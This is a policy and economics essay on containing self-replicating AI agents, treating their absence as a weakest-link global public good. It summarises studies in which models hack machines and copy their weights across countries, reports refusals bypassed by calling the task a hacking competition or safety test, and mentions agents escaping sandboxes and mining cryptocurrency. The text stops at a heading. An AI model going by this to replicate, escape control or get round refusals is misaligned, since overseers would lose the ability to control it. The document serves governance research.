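# Containing self-replicating AI agents as a weakest-link global public good

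## What are self-replicating AI agents, and what would it mean to contain them?

A self-replicating AI agent is an AI system that copies its model weights and the software that runs them onto another computer, and starts the copy there without human help. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. An agent is a model joined to a program, called a harness, that lets it run commands, move files and use the internet. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on testing advanced models, uses nearly the same definition, requiring that the replica be complete and working and that no person supervise the process. Such agents form a rogue population when they run with no person or organisation in control. Containment means keeping a rogue population from spreading, or removing it.

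Ordinary computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, have crossed borders for decades. In 2017 the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted the UK's National Health Service. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) argue that such worms are limited by their fixed set of break-in methods, so they stop spreading once owners repair the flaws those methods exploit. An AI agent could inspect an unfamiliar machine and work out a new way in. Repairs alone would then be less effective, and someone would have to find and remove the copies in every country where they ran. That makes containment an international problem. A single haven, a jurisdiction whose government cannot or will not remove the copies, might undo other countries' work.

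Researchers have also built prompts that spread from one AI email assistant to the next. These prompts fall outside the definition because the model itself stays on its provider's servers.

### What a copy needs to keep running

*RepliBench*, a 2025 set of tests from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), breaks replication into four abilities. An agent has to obtain its weights, install itself on new computers, get the money or computing power to run there, and stay there without coming back under human control. These abilities depend on physical resources: a disk that holds the weights, a processor with enough memory to run them, electricity, and a network connection if the copy is to do anything beyond its own machine.

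The hardware is expensive but not unusual. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a Palisade Research study, used one model whose weights fill about 119 gigabytes and which needs two data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), at a rental price of $5 to $8 an hour. The study's smaller models ran on a single GPU for $1 to $2 an hour. A rogue copy that rented the cheaper hardware would need roughly $9,000 to $17,500 a year, and it would have to open accounts. Opening accounts was a firm obstacle in UK AISI's 2025 tests. The models could handle cryptocurrency payments and order servers, but all of them failed a simulated identity check of the kind that financial firms run on new customers. AISI expected later models to do better as image generation improved.

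A copy that breaks into a computer needs no money, because the computer's owner pays for the hardware and power, but the owner may notice it. Any copy runs on a machine in some country, using that country's grid and one of its network providers, which gives governments a way to intervene.

### What laboratory tests have found

Palisade's study, from May 2026, comes closest to a demonstration of the full cycle. In each run the researchers set up two simulated computers, one with the agent and one with a vulnerable web application. A single prompt told the agent to break into the second machine, collect the login details there and install a complete working copy. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. The open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models run on their makers' servers and could not transfer their own weights,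 so they copied those of an open model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, instead. Air and colleagues obtained these results on the first target, leaving out the runs in which a model refused the task:

| Model doing the copying | Weights copied | Working copies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | its own | 9 of 47 runs (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 of 36 (6%) |
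| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 of 36 (33%) |

Leaving out refusals is reasonable when measuring ability, but it raises the success rates. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, and it produced a copy in about 15% of all 82. The Qwen models also refused often but inconsistently, and the researchers could get around those refusals by presenting the task as a hacking competition or a safety test.

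The researchers also tested whether copies could go on to copy themselves. They rented one machine each in Canada, the US, Finland and India and started Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian one. It broke into the next machine, installed itself and launched the copy, which did the same to the machine after that. The three hops took 2 hours 41 minutes, and the last copy was still able to continue when the researchers ended the experiment. This single run shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed. In repeated trials with the larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19% on the first hop to 9% on the second and 6% on the third. Multiplied together, those rates imply that about one attempt in a thousand would complete all three hops, though a real agent could try again after a failure.

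The conditions favoured the agents. Each target had one simple weakness and none of the defences that a company would normally run, and the login details were stored in the web application, where real ones seldom are. Nobody was looking for the copies, and the prompt named the target. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding GPU-equipped servers that are both reachable and open to attack, but they did not test this. However, each replication took only 30 to 60 minutes, while the median company takes ten days to detect an intrusion, according to an industry figure that the study cites.

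Guan and colleagues built a test network closer to an office's, with 33 isolated machines that included servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. They planted common real-world weaknesses on each. Their worm ran on a small open-weight model that fits on one GPU. In 15 seven-day runs, it spread to an average of 20.4 machines, and the longest chain of copies reached seven generations from the original. By reading published warnings, it also exploited three flaws that became public after the model's training ended. Machines too weak to run the model carried only the agent's program and sent queries to a captured GPU machine. This matters for the definition used here because the average of 20.4 includes both full copies and dependent ones, which would lose access to the model if someone cleaned up the GPU machines that served them.

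It is less clear whether replication needs data-centre hardware. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a report from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, Zhou and Freeman (2026) looked at cheap household devices. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026), they split a 26-billion-parameter model across fifteen Android TV boxes costing about $55 each, and it ran at 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. At that speed, a thousand tokens take about 43 minutes. In a second test, the model GLM-5.2 had to spread to eight emulated Android devices whose access port was open without a password. It reached all eight in four of five trials.

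Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* qualifies the term "self-replicating" by explaining that GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, ran on a separate server throughout and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the devices. No model small enough to fit on the devices can yet manage the whole sequence reliably. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Chris Canal, who runs the model-testing company EquiStamp, told Engadget in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that he would have guessed the summer of 2027. The difference hardly matters for governments, which would need longer than that to reach an agreement.

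All these tests measure whether an agent can replicate when told to. AISI's later *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, put measured replication ability at 5% in 2023 and 60% in 2025. There is less evidence on whether agents would replicate unprompted. Air and colleagues note that AISI saw no spontaneous attempt in any of its evaluations, but they also cite an experiment in which more than half of the tested models tried to replicate under operational pressure once they had access to a cluster of computers. Whether an agent would replicate unprompted may not matter much for containment, because a criminal group or an intelligence service could release a self-replicating agent on purpose. If its makers then lost control of it, the result would still be a rogue population.

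Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues concluded in *RepliBench* that the models they tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, although the best model had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of 20 groups of tasks. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated autonomous replication "speculative" in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, because the two studies they had on it pointed in opposite directions. Both judgments rest on systems from 2025 or earlier, and the Palisade results have superseded them on the narrow question of whether models can self-replicate. But Uuk and colleagues are still right that artificial test settings are a poor guide to what happens in the world.

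### The record outside the laboratory

AI agents have escaped their test environments. Air and colleagues cite an incident in which Anthropic's Mythos model found and exploited real weaknesses and escaped its sandbox, a sealed test environment. The incident involved no transfer of weights and no replication. In December 2025, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, scientists in China with links to Alibaba described an experimental agent that broke out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. That case is more relevant to how an agent could get money, because mining cryptocurrency can turn computing power into income.

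As of the latest reports, from November 2026, nobody had confirmed a self-sustaining rogue population. Anthropic said in October that no fully autonomous rogue replicator exists, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*, and La Nouvelle Tribune still described the danger as theoretical a month later. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied worms and botnets (networks of hijacked devices) since the early 2000s, told Engadget that he expects self-replicating models to come, but that their form and consequences are an open question. Uuk and colleagues warn that the most severe incidents might escape detection altogether, so the absence of reports is weaker evidence than it looks.

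### Control, elimination and eradication

Epidemiologists describe the spread of an infection with the reproduction number, R. Applied to agents, R is the average number of new copies that one existing copy produces before somebody removes it. It is the product of two quantities:

R = (new copies per day) × (days before removal)

If each copy makes R new copies on average, one copy leads to an average of Rⁿ copies in the nth generation. At R = 1.5, the tenth generation has about 58 copies. If R is below 1, the line dies out, and the expected total number of copies, including the first, is 1/(1 − R).

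The laboratory studies measured copying, but R depends just as much on removal. The nearest precedent for removal is Mirai, a botnet of routers and cameras that knocked large websites offline in 2016. According to figures that Anthropic cites, as reported by La Nouvelle Tribune, 92% of infections were gone within 14 days where internet providers quarantined infected customers, compared with 74% where customers received no notice. At a steady removal rate, the number of infected devices halves every 3.8 days with quarantine and every 7.2 days without it. A population grows when it doubles faster than removal halves it. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to double in a matter of days. If it takes five days, R is about 0.8 in a country whose providers quarantine, so the agent dies out, and about 1.4 in a country whose providers do not, so it multiplies. This is an illustration,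 not a forecast, because an agent able to adapt might resist removal in ways that Mirai could not.

Public health also has three terms for the aims of containment. Control means keeping the number of copies at a tolerable level. Elimination means reaching zero copies in one country. It takes continuing effort because new copies can arrive from abroad, and each arrival starts a short chain of replication even where R is below 1. Eradication means reaching zero in every country.

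Eradicating smallpox had a large benefit because countries could then stop vaccinating. Eradicating rogue agents would bring less of this benefit. Even if every running copy were deleted, the weights of open models would remain on public websites, and in some of Palisade's runs the agent downloaded the weights from such a site without anyone suggesting it. Someone could start a new population the next day, so countries would have to maintain their defences and keep monitoring. Anthropic's advice points towards control rather than eradication. It recommends hardening systems against replicators, but also preparing for a world in which, in La Nouvelle Tribune's French version, they are there to stay.

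### Why the absence of a rogue population is a global public good

Economists call something a public good if nobody can shut others out of the benefit and one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. A lighthouse is the textbook example. A global public good meets both conditions across countries.

The absence of a rogue population would be a global public good. Such agents could attack any machine they can reach, so their absence would protect every connected country, including those that did nothing to bring it about, and one country's safety would not reduce another's. This would hold even though countries would not all value that protection equally. Those with more computers have more to lose, and the size of the benefit would depend on how harmful the agents turned out to be. The possibilities UK AISI describes range from a minor annoyance, like a malignant spam bot, to costly cyberattacks.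 Some governments might even see an advantage in tolerating the agents. Air and colleagues list intelligence collection and sanctions evasion among the ways a state-aligned group could use them.

The three aims differ in how widely their benefits are shared. Much of the benefit of control is private, since a firm that secures its own servers, or a country whose providers quarantine infected customers, keeps most of the gain. Elimination benefits both the country that achieves it and its neighbours, which then face one fewer source of new copies. The benefit is fully shared only with eradication, where each government has a reason to hold back because it supplies all of its own effort but receives only a fraction of the gain. How much one country's shortfall then harms the others depends on the aggregation rule, which determines how each country's effort contributes to the amount of the good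 that all receive.

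## How do weakest-link and best-shot public goods differ?

Economists traditionally assumed that contributions to a public good add up, so that one country's effort can replace another's. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that other aggregation rules matter in practice, and Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, later corrected one of the paper's diagrams. Let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ be the contributions of n countries, and X the amount of the good that all of them receive. The rules are:

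- Sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Minimum, or weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- Maximum, or best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the three rules with the defences of a city. If the strength of a wall depends on its builders' combined labour, the sum rule applies. If the wall varies in height and attackers can climb over its lowest point, the minimum (weakest-link) rule applies. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, the maximum (best-shot) rule applies. Hirshleifer's example of the minimum rule was a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each resident builds a dyke along his own stretch of shore. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke and floods everyone.

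Free riding means enjoying a good while leaving others to provide it. Hirshleifer expected less of it under the minimum rule than under the sum rule, and more under the maximum rule. A resident of Anarchia who builds no dyke floods along with his neighbours, so he cannot rely on their dykes to protect him. In medical research, by contrast, if one laboratory's vaccine will serve the whole world, every country has a reason to wait for another to develop it, and once one country has committed itself, further efforts are redundant. Hirshleifer also thought that the minimum rule explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing his duty.

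### Three states under three rules

Suppose State A contributes 2 units of effort, State B 5 and State C 9. The table shows the amount of the good that all three receive, and how that amount changes if one state adds a unit or stops contributing.

| | Sum | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount all three receive | 16 | 2 | 9 |
| A adds one unit | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| B adds one unit | +1 | 0 | 0 |
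| C adds one unit | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| A stops contributing | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| B stops contributing | −5 | −2 | 0 |
| C stops contributing | −9 | −2 | −4 |

Under the minimum rule, only A can raise the level, but any of the three can bring it down to zero. Ten of the 16 units have no effect, because B and C could both cut back to 2 without changing what anyone receives, and they will if effort is any burden to them. Under the maximum rule, A and B can stop altogether, leaving C to supply 9 units by itself if it still thinks the benefit justifies the effort.

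Because effort is costly, states can have more incentive to contribute voluntarily under the minimum rule than under the sum rule. Suppose that each unit of the good is worth 3 to each of three states and each unit of effort costs 4. Under the sum rule, one more unit of effort brings the states a total benefit of 9, but the state that supplies it pays 4 and gets back only 3, so no state has an incentive to supply it.

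The gap disappears under the minimum rule if the states are identical and start from the same level. Each state must then add one unit to raise the level by one, for a total cost of 12 and a total benefit of 9. Each state pays 4 for a benefit of 3, so the step is not worthwhile for any state or for the group. If the benefit to each state were 5, the step would be worthwhile for each of them and for the group. In Varian's model, any number of identical participants can therefore reach the best result for the group without a central authority.

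### Why trust matters under the minimum rule

States are seldom identical. Let each state's preferred level be the amount it would choose if all the others were certain to match it, taking into account only its own benefits and costs. Suppose now that 2, 5 and 9 are the preferred levels of A, B and C. No state gains by exceeding the lowest contribution among the others, and no state wants to go above its own preferred level. Its best choice is therefore

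contribution = min(lowest contribution among the others, own preferred level)

A set of choices is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if no state can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. If all three states choose 1, a state that went up to 2 would make more effort and gain no extra protection. A state that dropped to 0 would save some effort but lose protection that it values more, because 1 is below every state's preferred level. So 1 is stable. Zero is also stable, since effort by one state achieves nothing while the others do nothing, and so is 2. At 3, A would drop back to 2, and B and C would then follow. *Weak links, good shots and other public good games* (Cornes and Hartley 2007) proves that, in general, a common level is stable if and only if it is in the range from zero to the smallest preferred level.

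All three states prefer 2 to 1, and 1 to 0. They could still get stuck at 0 if each doubted the others, and no state would be acting against its own interest by staying there. Their incentives limit the level to 2, but how close they come to it depends on what they expect of one another. Hirshleifer thought they would settle on 2, since every state prefers it to the other stable levels. Varian shows that this must happen if the states are rational and act in turn, because a state that moves first knows the others will match it up to their own preferred levels. When they all act at once, theory alone doesn't determine which stable level they will reach.

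Trust can't raise the level above 2, because A doesn't want more. In Hirshleifer's corrected diagram for two people, one person can gain only at the other's expense between their preferred levels, and the best level for the group lies within that range. Suppose a state's gain from a small rise in the common level, after paying its own share, equals its preferred level minus the current one. If the level moved from 2 to 5, A would lose 4.5, while B would gain 4.5 and C would gain 16.5. The best level for the group is about 5.3, well over twice what A would accept. B and C could compensate A and still come out ahead, which is the idea behind treaty models with transfers. Eradication may be harder, since in Scott Barrett's model the last state can refuse even after all the others have acted.

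Transfers of income also have different effects under the two rules. Under the sum rule, as Cornes and Hartley note, moving income between contributors leaves the total unchanged, within limits, because the state that receives money contributes more and the state that loses it contributes correspondingly less. The minimum rule has no such offset. If A's preferred level is 2 because it is poor, giving it money should raise that level and so give everyone more of the good. If A is indifferent to the problem, unconditional money may do much less.

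Contributors may not know why others give as much or as little as they do. Barbieri and Malueg (2019), in *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods*, analysed a game in which contributors don't know one another's costs. Lowering even one contributor's likely costs benefits them all, but making contributors more alike can reduce their payoffs. Sharing technology can bring large gains, though it sometimes has no effect. Exchanging non-binding messages can also bring large gains, but the messages can be useless if they allow for too little detail.

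### Weaker-link goods

Few international problems follow the minimum rule exactly, and Brooks argues in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* that even Anarchia doesn't. He imagines a square island that two residents split down the middle, so each has a coastline two sides long. In the standard account, if one resident builds no dyke, the other builds none either, because the sea would reach him across his neighbour's land. But he could extend his dyke along the boundary and stay dry whatever his neighbour did. The extension would raise the cost of a dyke of any given height by half, so he would build it lower than he would like.

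If the neighbour later wanted protection, he could use the boundary dyke and build only his own two sides. Together they would have built five sides, while a joint plan needs four. Cooperation still saves money in this version, but a resident is no longer defenceless if the other refuses to cooperate. For containment, too, much depends on how well a country can protect its own networks while copies of an AI agent keep running abroad.

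Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, think weaker-link goods describe most such problems better. Adding to the smallest contribution raises the level of a weaker-link good the most, but adding to larger ones still helps. Their examples include pest eradication and the precautions that network users take against computer viruses. Hirshleifer expressed the idea by ranking contributions from smallest to largest and giving larger ones less weight. If A, B and C contribute 2, 5 and 9, and the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the level is 2 + 2.5 + 2.25 = 6.75. An extra unit from A raises it by 1, one from B by 0.5 and one from C by 0.25. Equal weights of 1 would give the sum rule, and weights of 1, 0 and 0 would give the minimum rule.

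Free riding can return once larger contributions count for something. In Arce and Sandler's examples, two states each contribute 0, 1 or 2 units, at a cost of 2 per unit. The benefit to each state before costs depends on how quickly returns diminish:

| Contributions | Benefit to each, slowly diminishing returns | Benefit to each, quickly diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 2 | 3 |
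| 1 and 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 and 0 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 2 and 1 | 6 | 6.5 |
| 2 and 2 | 8 | 8 |

When returns diminish slowly, matching contributions of 0, 1 or 2 units are stable, as under the minimum rule. Outcomes in which one state contributes one unit more than the other are also stable. When returns diminish quickly, and leaving aside strategies that involve chance, an outcome is stable only if one state contributes 1 unit and the other contributes nothing. The first unit is valuable enough for one state to supply it alone, and the other state then gains too little from contributing. After costs, the contributor gets 1 and the free rider gets 3, although each would get 4 if both contributed 2 units.

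The slow case has seven stable outcomes partly because several choices leave a state just as well off as before. Cornes and Hartley let contributors choose any amount, and found that a broad family of weaker-link rules produces only one equilibrium. As these rules come closer to the strict minimum, that equilibrium usually doesn't approach the highest stable level. This is a theoretical reason to doubt Hirshleifer's expectation that states would settle at that level.

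### What people do in experiments

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested all three rules in the laboratory. When participants contributed in turn, their behaviour strongly confirmed the theory, which predicts the least free riding under the minimum rule and the most under the maximum rule. When they made sealed contributions simultaneously, their behaviour moved only partway towards the theoretical ideal. The sealed version seems closer to containment, where one government can't easily see how hard another is working.

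Larger groups did much worse. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, reported a series of experiments that Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes in detail. Groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates each chose an effort from 1 to 7, without talking to one another. After each round they learned the lowest effort in the group, which determined their pay:

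pay = $0.60 + $0.20 × (lowest effort) − $0.10 × (own effort)

Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. Everyone choosing the same number, from 1 to 7, was an equilibrium, and all the students earned the most when that number was 7. Their first choices varied widely, but within ten rounds 72% of them were choosing 1.

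Van Huyck and colleagues then made effort free, so that choosing 7 carried no risk. In the first round 84% of students chose 7, and by the fifth 96% did, so they evidently understood the game. When the researchers brought the cost back, 84% of students fell to the lowest effort within five rounds, despite their recent success together at the highest.

Pairs behaved differently under the same pay formula. When the same two students stayed together, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds, but efforts showed no clear trend when students changed partners every round.

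The larger the group, the more confident each student must be in every other member. If the others each choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 is worthwhile with these payoffs only if the chance that they all choose 7 is at least 50%. In a pair, a student must be at least 50% sure of one partner. In a group of 15, a student must be about 95% sure of each of the 14 others, assuming that they choose independently. In a group of 193, the number of United Nations member states, the figure is 99.6%. Governments have embassies, inspectors and years to negotiate, so they needn't fail as the students did. But a state would need far more confidence in each partner in an agreement among many states than in an agreement between two.

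A comparison experiment suggests that the minimum rule, and not just the size of the groups, caused the collapse. Van Huyck and colleagues also had groups of nine play a game in which each student's pay depended on the group's median effort and on how close their own effort was to it. These groups almost always settled at their first-round median. The median is more stable because a few low choices don't move it much, whereas a single one is enough to lower the minimum.

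Players in these games knew how much effort each result required. In *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) removed that certainty. They put 580 students in Vienna into groups of ten and gave each student 20 tokens. The first ten tokens a student contributed cost €0.10 each, and each further token cost €0.50. Each contributed token paid every group member €0.05, but if the group missed a threshold, every member lost €15.

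Under the minimum rule, every member had to reach the threshold individually. Under the sum rule, the group as a whole had to reach ten times that amount. Some groups knew that the threshold was 15 tokens per person. The others knew only that it lay somewhere in a range. Before contributing, the students exchanged non-binding pledges and proposals. The average chances of reaching the threshold were:

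| | Threshold known to be 15 | Between 14 and 16 | Between 10 and 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum rule | 90% | 46% | 15% |
| Sum rule | 60% | 74% | 50% |

With a known threshold, groups did better under the minimum rule, as Hirshleifer's argument would suggest. Everyone could see that 15 was the amount to give and that giving less would make the group fail. Uncertainty about the threshold reversed the ranking, even though average contributions hardly changed. With the wide range of thresholds, 5% of students under the minimum rule contributed nothing. At that rate, about 40% of groups of ten would include at least one person who gave nothing, which matches the share of groups that were certain to fail because someone had given less than the lowest possible threshold.

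Nonbinding pledges helped. In an earlier round without them, only 30% of groups under the minimum rule would have reached the known threshold, and the average chance of reaching it with the wide range was 2%. Carlsson and colleagues had only eight to ten groups for each version of the game, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The evidence on the sum rule also conflicts. In an earlier experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, uncertainty about the threshold cut the success rate under that rule from 80% to 7%.

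The fall under the minimum rule is the result that matters most for containment, because the threshold for containment is also uncertain. Nobody knows how fast governments would have to remove copies to keep R below 1. A treaty that set a specific standard, such as a deadline for removing reported copies, would give governments a number to aim for, even if that number turned out to be slightly wrong.

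### From dykes to computer systems

Varian applied these rules to computer security. He had in mind teams of programmers and system administrators whose combined work determines whether a system holds up. Each participant i receives a value vᵢ if the system works and pays cᵢ for each unit of effort. The expected payoff is

P(F) × vᵢ − cᵢ × xᵢ

where F is the sum, minimum or maximum of the efforts, and P(F) is the probability that the system works. A participant whose effort makes a difference keeps increasing it until the next unit costs more than the improvement is worth.

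If the probability of failure is e^(−F), each participant stops adding effort when that probability equals its own ratio of cost to value, cᵢ/vᵢ. Suppose three network operators value the system equally and have ratios of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40. Under the minimum rule, the system fails 40% of the time even if they coordinate as well as they can, because the operator with the highest ratio won't do more. Under the sum rule, it fails 5% of the time, because the operator with the lowest ratio provides all the effort and the others free ride. Voluntary effort is too low in both cases, since the best failure rates for the group would be about 18% under the minimum rule and 1.7% under the sum rule.

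Adding a fourth operator with a ratio of 0.60 would raise the failure rate under the minimum rule to 60% and leave the rate under the sum rule at 5%. A fourth operator with a ratio of 0.02 would cut the sum-rule rate to 2% and leave the minimum-rule rate unchanged. Varian finds that, in general, as participants with varied costs join, systems become more reliable under the sum rule and less reliable under the minimum rule. This result is discouraging for containment, which needs effort from every country with computers.

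Varian also considered which legal rules would produce the level of effort that is best for the group. Under the sum rule, a court can impose a fine equal to the others' losses on the participant who could have prevented the failure most cheaply. Under the minimum rule, making one participant compensate the others for every failure doesn't generally work, because those who expect full compensation have no reason to make an effort, and their neglect is enough to make the system fail. A negligence rule can solve this. The court sets a standard of care, and a participant pays for a failure only if its effort fell below that standard. The standard also gives participants one of the many stable levels of effort to aim for. States have no court that can impose such a rule on all of them, but they could write the standard into a treaty.

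Unlike the sea behind a dyke, attackers of computer systems respond to the defences they face. A simple extension of Varian's model has one defender and one attacker, and the outcome depends on the difference between their efforts. If the defender's cost of effort is lower relative to its potential loss than the attacker's is relative to its potential gain, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter it. If the attacker has the lower ratio, the defender has to make the greatest effort it can, and the attacks continue anyway. A self-replicating agent on hijacked hardware pays nothing for its computing power, so it may well have the lower ratio.

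## Is one sheltering jurisdiction enough to defeat containment?

The claim that one haven can undo every other country's work assumes that copies can move between countries, that the haven has enough hardware to run them, that it stays connected to other countries' networks, and that copies leaving it can establish themselves elsewhere. If all four assumptions hold, no other country can count on staying at zero copies, and eradication fails. Control may still be possible, because it requires only that the other countries remove copies faster than they multiply.

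The claim also assumes that copies in the haven survive if the government leaves them alone. They may not, because the owner of a hijacked computer has a reason to remove them whatever the government does. A population can last only if owners don't notice the copies, can't remove them, or profit from them, perhaps because the copies pay rent.

### Movement and connection

There is good evidence that AI agents can move between countries. In Palisade's single trial, a model copied itself through machines in four countries. The study's larger model has 119 gigabytes of weights, which would take about 16 minutes to send at one gigabit per second, or a little over two and a half hours at 100 megabits per second. An agent that uses an open model can instead download the weights at its destination, so only its own much smaller program has to cross the border.

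A haven would normally stay connected to the internet because its own banks, businesses and government need it. Cutting the country off would make this assumption false, but it would also do some harm to everyone who deals with the country.

Connection also lets people or agents use a chip from far away. Lennart Heim, who studies AI chips and export controls, explained in ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls* that AI chips differ from missiles because a company can build a data centre anywhere and use it remotely. Agents in a haven could likewise rent or hijack machines abroad, but they would keep losing those machines because the host countries remove copies. The haven is particularly valuable to the agents because their copies can last there.

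### Where the hardware is

AI computing is concentrated in very few countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the computing capacity of AI chips acquired since 2022 is in the US and about 10% is in China, leaving 18% for all other countries combined. Those other countries used about 30% of the electricity that data centres consumed in 2024, according to Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026), so their share of ordinary computing is probably larger than their share of AI computing.

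The concentration is increasing. The US took 78% of new capacity in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same data (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). Epoch AI worked out the national shares largely from customs records. It could do this because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. In an explainer, the Indian news outlet ABP Live puts India, the world's most populous country, at 1.6% of the total.

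Many countries have almost no computing capacity for AI. Mreža's *Globalna AI računalna središta*, a Croatian article on an Oxford University analysis, reports that only 33 countries have cloud data centres that can train or run AI models, and 24 have the hardware to train advanced ones. The count covers cloud services, so it would miss servers that private companies or universities own for their own use.

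The number of data centres in a country is a poor guide to how much AI hardware it has. La Nación's *Estados Unidos concentra la mayor cantidad de centros de datos* lists 5,427 for the US, 529 for Germany, 523 for the UK and 449 for China. Yet *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that Germany, the UK and Japan now play only marginal roles in the largest AI systems, while China has the second-largest share of AI computing.

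Estimates of China's AI computing power vary widely. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound because much of the country's infrastructure is hard to observe. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the capacity of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese users reach remotely. Its estimate is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, a unit that compares chips by peak speed with Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip. ChinaTalk is confident in that figure only to within a factor of ten.

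Chip smuggling into China suggests that it would be hard to keep hardware out of a haven. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025, despite US export controls. Malaysia seems to have been one route, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A haven would need far fewer chips to keep a population of rogue agents running, although a small country might not have China's network of buyers and brokers.

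The chips in a haven may also belong to foreign companies, which often build data centres outside their home countries. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Even if a government did nothing, the American owner of its largest data centre might remove the copies there. Hardware that belongs to the haven's government, or to local firms with little business abroad, would be much safer for the agents.

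### How many copies a small haven could hold

Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centred AI, puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. That figure allows a rough upper limit on the population of a haven. Palisade's smaller models ran on one data-centre GPU and its larger one on two. GLM-5.2, the model with 744 billion parameters in Anthropic's tests, would need at least ten H100s if each parameter took up one byte, since an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. The table shows how many copies would fit if they took over every AI chip in the country:

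| Share of world capacity | H100-equivalents | Copies needing one GPU | Copies needing two | Copies needing ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% (India's share) | 273,600 | 273,600 | 136,800 | 27,360 |
| 0.1% | 17,100 | 17,100 | 8,550 | 1,710 |
| 0.01% | 1,710 | 1,710 | 855 | 171 |

India is included only for scale. The numbers are rough because H100-equivalents measure speed, while the number of copies depends mostly on memory. They are also far too high for any real country, because owners would be using most of the chips themselves. If the agents held a tenth of the chips in a country with 0.01% of world capacity, they could run about 171 copies of a one-GPU model.

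Even that could be a serious source of new copies. A population of 171 copies would create 50 new ones abroad each day if each copy succeeded about once every three and a half days. Replication would be fast enough, since a single one took an hour or less in Palisade's laboratory. The constraint would probably be finding enough vulnerable machines with suitable hardware.

The number of copies also understates how much work they can do, because one running model can serve several agents at once. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on an Epoch AI index, compares chips by how many agent requests they can handle simultaneously. On paper, Nvidia's GB300 can handle eight times as many as the older H200, but in a test with one large model the GB300 reached only about half its calculated speed. The combined capacity of all AI chips sold, measured this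 way, grew 4.6 times between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026.

Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. A haven's capacity could therefore grow quickly even if its share of the world's chips stayed the same.

Which countries could be havens depends on the model. To copy one of the most advanced models, an agent would first have to steal the weights from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. It would then need several scarce chips for each copy, preferably in one place, which rules out most countries and makes the copies easier to find. The weights of a small open model are already public, and a single GPU in a university or games studio may be enough to run it.

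Hardware scarcity may help containment only for a while. If small models improve as fast as Zhou and Freeman expect, and a capable agent can run at a useful speed on household devices, almost any country could become a haven.

### What a haven does to other countries

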